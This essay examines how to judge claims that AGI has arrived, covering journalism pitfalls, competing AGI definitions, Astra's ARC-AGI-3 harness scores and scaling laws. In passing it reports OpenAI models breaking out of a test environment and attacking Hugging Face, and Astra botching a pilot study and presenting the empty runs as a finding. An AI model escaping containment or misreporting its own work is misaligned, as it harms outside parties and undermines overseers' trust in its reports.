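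For AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan read more than 50 articles from five publications and listed the recurring errors. They counted 19 problems in one *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, an education product. The feature took nearly all its information from company spokespeople. Several of the pitfalls apply to the Gato stories, including false claims about what a system can do, treating a company's researchers as neutral, and playing down limitations. The list is useful for spotting errors but doesn't measure how common they are.

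None of these studies measured what readers came to believe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites European surveys in which differences in media framing correlate with differences in public opinion. But that may be partly because people choose newspapers that suit the views they already hold. Vicsek and her colleagues caution that audiences rarely just adopt a newspaper's framing. Yet her university, Corvinus University of Budapest, claimed in a press release, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), that media framing strongly influences expectations about AI. The study only counted what articles contained, so it cannot establish that.

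### Headlines about the "AGI era"

Brockman made his September 2026 remarks about AGI at a press briefing before the launch of Astra. Siegler predicted on launch day that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", and he was nearly right. Fried's headline for Axios used those words and attributed them to OpenAI. Constantin's headline named Brockman and attributed to him the claim that AGI "has arrived", though he had hedged. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) appeared four days after the launch, once there had been time to ask outsiders.

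"OpenAI says" is easier to defend here than "DeepMind says" was in 2022, because OpenAI's president was speaking at the company's own event. But Constantin's headline is less accurate than the 2022 one about what the speaker said.

The words "Experts disagree" also need checking. Information Age quoted two Australian specialists. Toby Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, which is a stricter standard than the one in OpenAI's charter. He also predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, but a prediction is not a test result. Rebecca Johnson objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, showing that Astra falls short is as hard as showing that it qualifies. Both positions are reasonable, but two specialists' views don't establish what the field as a whole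 thinks.

### When coverage plays down progress

A reporter who distrusts hype can err the other way, as Greene did when he dismissed GPT-3 as a dead end. The three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied were more measured, but they may still have left their readers badly prepared. More than half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, some described its development as slow and step by step, and only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses. The last articles date from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The reporters were often right about the products of the time, but describing AI's current weaknesses accurately does little to show how long they will last. Articles that stop there leave readers to assume that little will change.

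Warnings against hype can also go out of date. The first pitfall Kapoor and Narayanan list is describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, or implying that they soon may. The fourth is comparing AI with human skills, since they say AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings. This was sensible advice in 2022, but a reporter who strictly avoided the first pitfall in 2026 could not have reported that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

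## Restate the claim so that it can be shown right or wrong

A claim can be quoted accurately and still be too vague to show right or wrong. Anyone can confirm that Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, but he didn't say which tasks Astra would have to fail for the claim to be false. A reader can rewrite such a claim as a sentence with five blanks (which system, what it can do, how well compared with which people, by what date, and with what probability) and see how many the speaker filled.

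### The five blanks

- **System.** The claim may concern one model that people can buy, a model inside a company, or everything the industry has built taken together. It should also cover the harness, which is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees during a test.
- **Tasks.** "Most work" and "any mental task" need a list, or at least a rule for drawing up one.
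- **Level.** An average adult, an experienced professional and the best person in the world are very different opponents.
- **Date.** "Soon" is not a date, and neither is "era".
- **Probability.** Without one, a speaker can describe a miss afterwards as a long shot and a hit as a firm prediction.

Here is a made-up, fully specified claim. There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2028, one AI system on public sale will do paid computer work without human help, and that clients who don't know who did the work will prefer its results to an experienced professional's on more than half of 200 randomly chosen jobs.

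Forecasters write the rules for settling such a claim in advance and call them resolution criteria. Small details matter, including the number of jobs in the test. If the system wins 120 of the 200 jobs, its score is 60% with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so "more than half" is fairly safe. If it wins 12 of 20, the score is the same but the margin is about 21 points, so the true share could easily be below half.

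Few speakers fill all five blanks. It is fairer to fill the rest from the speaker's own earlier words, such as a company's published definition, and mark anything still missing "not stated" than to choose whichever reading makes the speaker look most foolish or most wise.

### What each definition counts as success

The test in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", leaves open whether physical work counts. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Measured by wages, a system that beat people at all those jobs and nothing else would fall just short of "most". Other jobs include some desk work, such as a nurse's paperwork, which might push the total over half. The AI governance specialist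 Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same system could then pass in one country and fail in another. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which is even vaguer.

Google DeepMind's scheme, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues set out in *Levels of AGI* (2023), leaves out physical work and rates systems separately on breadth and performance. A system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of mental tasks. The higher levels are "competent" (the median skilled adult), "expert" (the top 10% of skilled adults), "virtuoso" (the top 1%) and "superhuman". Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging. The scheme replaces "is it AGI?" with "which level is it?", which is easier to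 answer, but the paper does not supply the list of tasks needed to settle it.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person can. Its co-founder François Chollet argued in 2019 that high skill at a task proves little if the system had unlimited practice, so one should measure how little experience it needs to learn a new one. A system that needed a million examples of each job would not meet this definition, even if it could do most of the world's office work.

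*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities drawn from psychology, each worth 10%, including mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The total can therefore mislead, because a model could score 90% and still be unable to remember any past conversation.

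Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford set the lowest bar. They argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived with language models because these could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People are different in this respect, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. His argument makes a good case that language models have breadth, but it sets almost no minimum for how well they must perform. Most people who ask whether human-level AI is close want to know about both.

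### One system, several verdicts

The same model can pass one of these definitions and fail another without any dispute about the facts.

| Definition | What counts as success | Where Astra stands |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, including untrained ones | Passes, as models did in 2023 |
| DeepMind, "emerging" | Unskilled person's level across many mental tasks | Passes |
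| DeepMind, "competent" | Median skilled adult's level on most mental tasks | Unsettled without an agreed task list |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Unsettled, and doubtful if physical work counts |
| ARC Prize | Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Does very well on ARC Prize's own test, but the foundation does not claim that it is AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten mental abilities | Probably fails while it relies on notes for long-term memory |

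The last row depends on a disagreement about memory. Hendrycks and his colleagues treat long prompts and outside storage as ways of masking a missing ability. Brockman told Stratechery that the real question is whether the system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that it is a detail whether memory sits in a model's weights or in a scratchpad of notes. An employer who only cares about finished work would probably side with Brockman. Someone who wants to know whether a model can build up ten years of experience in a job has more reason to side with Hendrycks until somebody shows that notes can hold that much experience.

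AGI Society lists several older proposed tests, which produce still more verdicts. One is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a model without a body cannot attempt it. Another is Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people do for pay.

### Altman: AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026

Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarised Altman's answer as an estimate that the company would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026.

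That gives the date and partly identifies the system, some model inside OpenAI, but leaves out the tasks, the level and the probability. Altman also has considerable control over the outcome, because he runs the company that would make the declaration. OpenAI could make the estimate come true by declaring AGI in December, whatever the model can do, or make it fail by withholding a declaration for legal or commercial reasons, however capable the model is. In effect he has predicted an announcement, and outsiders can check only whether OpenAI makes it. The deadline is 31 December, so the estimate cannot have failed yet.

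The word "internally" has some basis. According to AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced its Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. So stronger unreleased systems do exist. But success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in most other work, and AGI Society also warns that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system may have them all.

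A testable version of Altman's claim is that by 31 December 2026 OpenAI will have a single internal model that outperforms experienced professionals on more than half of a random sample of paid work, as judged by outside testers with access to the model. Altman did not say this, but if he rejected it, we would at least learn from his reasons what he did mean.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a narrower prediction, aiming to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Latent Space reports that he now says Astra is one. The date and role are clear, and an intern is a familiar standard, but Pachocki judged the result himself. An outside laboratory could check his claim by giving Astra and human interns the same month of assignments and having supervisors grade the work blind.

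Altman's estimate is harder to use because he has himself criticized the term AGI. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg it had become "a very sloppy term", and on the *Sources* podcast in 2026 he said it was at best very poorly defined. Information Age quoted him as calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", but the fuller quotation in 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows he said he was going to call it that. Either way, a date for reaching AGI can't be much more precise than the speaker's idea of AGI.

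He had also claimed that AGI had basically arrived, and then withdrawn the claim. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes a Forbes profile in which he said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. The original claim could have been shown to be false, but calling it "spiritual" removed that possibility, since no test result bears on a spiritual claim. His remark about breakthroughs is more useful because it implies that AGI has not been built. A reader can hold him to that, and ask which breakthroughs he had in mind and whether they have happened since.

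### Brockman: "the AGI era"

Brockman made several statements of different strength in early September, and headlines often merged them. The weakest was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which is true if even one sensible person could feel that way. He also said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that it "might be about this model". The strongest was a personal opinion, "I do think we're there". AGI Society credits this remark to the Stratechery interview, but it does not appear there. 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, places it in the call with reporters before the launch.

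Brockman qualified all of this heavily, giving his own opinion without committing OpenAI to anything. Siegler quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Fried reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

Brockman told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a claim about what people believe, so a polling firm could test it. It could be restated as a prediction that, within three months of the release of OpenAI's next major model, more than half of a representative sample of adults who have used it will say that it meets their own idea of AGI. The pollster would have to fix the wording and the sample beforehand, because AI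 researchers, office workers and the general public may well answer differently. A majority saying yes would support Brockman's claim, but it would not show that the model can do most paid work.

His remark about looking back can be settled too, but only around September 2028, and only if someone decides now whom to ask.

### Huang: "AGI has arrived"

Huang's claim is the most definite. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) presents it as a response to Astra's launch, so it is fairly clear which system he meant, and "has arrived" fixes the date. He didn't hedge, which suggests a probability near 100%. But he didn't specify any tasks or level of performance.

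Unlike Altman's internal model, Astra is on sale, so anyone who pays for it can test it, but Huang hasn't accepted a standard for judging the results. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, he is right, but AGI had arrived about three years before he said so. If he meant that Astra matches people at every mental task, one lasting weakness would prove him wrong. His comment to investors in August that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks doesn't clarify his standard, because a system that is general only for certain tasks isn't general in the ordinary sense.

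TechSpot reports that he made a more specific claim in March, saying that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. To make this testable, the claim could be restated as a prediction that, by a named date, an AI system will have made all the management decisions at a company worth at least $1 billion for a full year, and the company will have done no worse than similar firms with human managers. Auditors could check the result, but one success could be luck, so a real test would need several companies.

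| | Altman | Brockman | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An internal OpenAI model | The previous model, Astra or the next one | Astra |
| Doing what | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Level | Whatever OpenAI would call AGI | "Most people's" threshold | Not stated |
| Date | End of 2026 | About now | 6 September 2026 |
| Probability | None given | None given ("I think", "might") | None given, but no hedge |
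| Who could check | OpenAI, unless it admits outside testers | A pollster | Any Astra user, once there is a standard |

Denials that human-level AI is close also need to be restated so that they can be tested. Take Walsh's prediction that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If physical tasks count, he is already right, because Astra cannot tie a shoelace. If they don't, someone could collect 200 on-screen tasks that at least nine in ten eight-year-olds complete, agree how many consistent failures would prove Walsh right, and then run Astra on each task several times. Two failures would be enough, because he said "things". Walsh is probably right, but two odd failures in 200 would not show that Astra is far from human level at most work.

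### Can anyone define AGI well enough to predict it?

Johnson thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing details. She says AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". A high score, she argues, shows that a system does well on a test, but cannot by itself establish that the system has reached a different category of intelligence. Walsh adds that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is supposed to be general. If they are right, "AGI by 2030" may be too vague to be either true or false.

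They are right about the bare word, but Johnson's own questions about the phrase "generally smarter than humans" suggest a solution. She asks "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and then under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. These questions mostly correspond to the first three blanks. Once a speaker answers them, the prediction no longer depends on what intelligence is, just as a doctor can predict a patient's blood pressure without a theory of health.

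Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people using different definitions or predicting different things. Some forecasters mean the date when a system can do the work, others the date when businesses use it, and others the date when society changes as a result. These dates could be decades apart. But Sarma and colleagues also say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Better definitions would not end that disagreement, which is about the world and is the part worth arguing over.

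For planning, they recommend concrete events that would prompt governments to rethink their assumptions, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The first mainly needs a set of projects and a required success rate to be testable. The second is unclear despite the number, because 50% could refer to researchers' hours, to experiments or to the value of the results. It is also unclear whether the milestone would be met if AI wrote nearly all the code in a laboratory but people still chose every research question.

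A machine can reach a narrow milestone without being generally intelligent, as chess programs did, so it helps to use a varied set of milestones. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and, though they expected different outcomes, agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The threshold of eight is arbitrary, and someone else might reasonably choose seven or nine, but setting it beforehand keeps either side from changing it to suit the results.

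## Check the test scores: the GPT-6 Astra case

When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and got 99.9% with one and 62.7% with the other. Both scores are correct, but each measures how Astra performs with a particular harness.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

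The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical participant may well have failed several.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs, compared with the median for the testers who finished the same level:

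level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A system earns a little extra for using fewer actions than people, but no game can score above 100%.

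Under these rules, a system that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, at human pace, would score 6.7%. In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did worse.

A score of 62.7% is harder to interpret because different kinds of play could produce it. A system that finished every level but used about 26% more actions than people would score about that much. A system that used as many actions as people but failed the last level of every five-level game would score 66.7%.

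### What the adapter changes

A game can last for hundreds of turns, and the model receives a new request at each one. The two harnesses differ in what they carry from one request to the next. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, it works roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the current picture of the game and asks for an action.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that contains its action.
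3. The standard harness leaves the model to decide what to keep, in notes that it writes in the visible reply. If the model works out that yellow tiles open doors but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again.
4. OpenAI's adapter also carries the private reasoning forward, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.
5. When the conversation grows long, the adapter condenses the earlier part so that the model can go on using it. Developers call this compaction.

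OpenAI says in a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its harness changes two settings and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
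| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score much more than the reasoning effort did. With reasoning switched off (bottom row), the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from keeping the earlier conversation. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took about a quarter of the time.

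### The comparison that spread

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. But Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the 92-point gap is due to the better model. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in the footnote but did not mention Sol's.

With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. Astra's 99.9% came with the adapter, so a fair comparison would require running Sol with it too, and Sol might then do far better than 7.8%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. That 30.2% was also the best earlier result in OpenAI's table, and Astra's standard score was about double it.

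Some reporters got this right on launch day. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, gave both results. But Latent Space said Astra was "completely saturating" the test. The Next Web printed 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses, and its article *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Astra had reached human parity on a test OpenAI did not administer. ARC Prize did run the test, which perhaps made the missing caveat harder to notice. The Next Web later admitted the mistake and explained it in detail.

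The headline on its correction exaggerates in the opposite direction, though, since Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't describe the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because the adapter changes what the model retains and doesn't advise it on how to play.

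### Beating the human baseline

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. It now accepts that the best models, once they understand how a game works, generally play about as efficiently as people.

The human figure is an imperfect standard. ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for finishing a game regardless of how many moves they took, so people trying to save moves might have done better. But the median excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is harder to beat than the average tester. Astra was also expensive. The maximum-effort run with the adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 a game if it covered all 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted,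 before bonuses.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When the foundation launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its position is consistent, though it may look like moving the goalposts. The models' failure in March showed that they lacked an ability any human-level AI would need. Astra's success shows that it has this ability, at least in small games, but not whether it has the other abilities human-level AI would need.

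### Which harness is the right test?

In March ARC Prize barred harnesses from its official leaderboard. It had found that a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had designed the harness using a few public games, so a high score partly measured their ingenuity. ARC Prize argued that a future AGI would not need this kind of outside help.

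That objection is much weaker against OpenAI's adapter, which is a general way of retaining information. Human players remember much of the game from one move to the next, and customers have no reason to use Astra without that ability. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model, but it acknowledges that any developer can switch on the same features. ARC-AGI-3's designers had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' products.

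There is still a good case for the standard harness. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and Astra lost more than a third of its marks when it had to rely on it. Outsiders can also read the notes, such as Astra's "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and see what the model was tracking. The standard harness is also better for comparing models, because every company's model can use the same interface.

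The score with the adapter seems the fairer test of the claim that Astra is AGI, because the claim is about what a system on sale can do. The standard score is a better measure of Astra's lead over other models until ARC Prize has run those models with their own adapters. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

### Scores that changed after the launch

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Some changed again the next day:

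| Score | First copy, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

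In a later version of the post, all five figures match the first copy again.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate, and that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers cannot buy. OpenAI had also taken the post down for a while. It would not disclose why, but said the reason was unrelated to the scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described "benchmaxxing", a less innocent practice in which companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted companies to say what they had changed.

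Random variation could explain the change in Astra's hallucination rate if the test was small enough. With 500 questions, a score of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a second run could plausibly score near 2%. With 5,000 questions, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's system card, the technical document released with the model, does not give the number of questions.

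The ARC-AGI-3 score changed from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to reporters before the launch to 99.9% in the published post. This change has a simpler explanation. ARC Prize measured the first score at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with the best of the six. A note on the post does say that scores are the highest at any effort level. These changes make little difference to whether Astra is AGI, but they are a good reason not to take a small lead on launch day seriously.

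### Tests of ordinary work

Other scores in the same post were far from perfect. Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. On an index of many tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and behind Fable 5.1's 65.7. Astra came first on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. An index that gives more weight to mathematics will therefore favour Astra.

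Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt without help.

Astra and Fable 5.1 scored highest, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

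*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the staff standard on any task. The six included the two that top Epoch's index, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at work.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Astra can take over any desk job, but weaker evidence about most jobs. The tasks come from one demanding employer, and "none" partly reflects how Epoch chooses them. If a test drops the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always seem to fail at the rest. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

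The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. Human judges compare an AI's finished freelance project with a paid professional's, and the AI's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. That is a sixfold rise, but still well short of "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter. These results predate Astra, and freelance projects are not a random sample of the economy, so they can't settle whether Astra meets that standard.

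In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) suggests "jagged" as a useful name for this pattern. He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He calls the model jagged because it often performs at an expert level but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### What the mathematical proofs add

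A famous open problem is a useful test because nobody can have trained the model on the answer. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the help of Claude. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could check the result without reading that draft because Alpöge also posted the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

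Astra has its own results on gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. Astra helped to reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, and that part had not changed for more than 80 years.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only repeats what people have already written. But they show great depth in one field, and AGI also requires breadth. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 argued in March that reasoning models do best where they have a lot of background knowledge and can check answers exactly. Mathematics offers both, but research planning has no automatic check on whether an experiment is worth running. That may be why Astra could improve an 80-year-old result and still misread its own pilot study.

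It also matters which model did the work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an internal model stronger than Astra. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 by its third day. These results show what the companies' strongest systems can do, and perhaps what customers will be able to buy later, but they aren't evidence about Astra, which is a different model. To find out whether Astra could have solved Navier–Stokes, someone would have to give it the same problem with as many agents and as much time.

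The same applies to failures. Astra's mistakes at Epoch tell us little about the internal model that Altman expects OpenAI to call AGI.

### Questions to ask about any score

1. Who ran the test? ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI measured Astra's hallucination rate itself. It also ran its rival's Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. A company may not know how to get the best from a competitor's model, or may not try very hard.

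2. Under what conditions? Look for the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Four attempts are only as good as one if somebody can tell which answer is right.

3. Against which people? Astra beat the median member of the public at ARC-AGI-3's games. At the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that Epoch uses as a test, it won 17% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

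4. Could the model have trained on the answers? Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which involves attacking known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen these flaws, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39%. The new flaws may simply be harder, but 100% was clearly a poor guide to how Astra would do on fresh ones. ARC Prize keeps most of its games private for this reason. That does not stop a company from training on large numbers of similar games, which could raise a score without making the model much better at anything else.

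5. What does the test leave out? AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. For the Turing test, and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot account for, its table cites evidence from earlier GPT models because it had no result for Astra. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other abilities on the list.

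## Test the argument from trends

A test score describes one system at one time, so people who argue that human-level AI is close usually draw a line through several years of results and extend it. Their argument depends on what the line measures and whether there is a reason to expect the trend to continue. Scaling laws were the background to de Freitas's claim in 2022. Many current claims rely on a newer measure called the time horizon.

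### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grow. A common form of the law is:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is compute and L is the loss. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the error above that floor, and α sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows.

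Suppose the floor is 1.7, the error above it is 1.0 today, and α is 0.05. These numbers are made up, but exponents for language models are often this small.

| Compute | Error above the floor | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.00 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 2.59 | 7.5% |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 2.49 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 2.41 | 9.0% |
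| 1,000,000 times | 0.50 | 2.20 | 11.1% |

Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the error above the floor, so halving that error takes about a million times as much compute. Using ten times the compute that OpenAI used for Astra would take more than a million GPUs, or a training run ten times as long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that the slope differs from one setting to another. It treats the law as a local pattern in data that may not hold far outside the measured range.

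The formula predicts a model's error on text, called loss, but not when the model will be able to do a particular job. Ability can change much more abruptly than loss. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden jump in the task. To forecast that jump from a scaling law, someone would also need to know how loss translates into success at each step, which is unknown for most jobs.

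A scaling law is good evidence that a bigger model will predict text better, but much weaker evidence that it will match human abilities.

### Was it "all about scale"?

De Freitas had evidence beyond loss curves, since larger versions of Gato also did better at their tasks. But over the next four years the companies did more than make the same kind of model bigger, so his claim is hard to judge.

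Larger training runs seem to have brought less improvement than some people hoped. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without a very large jump in ability. The scaling law gives some reason to expect this, because each tenfold increase in scale lowers loss only modestly.

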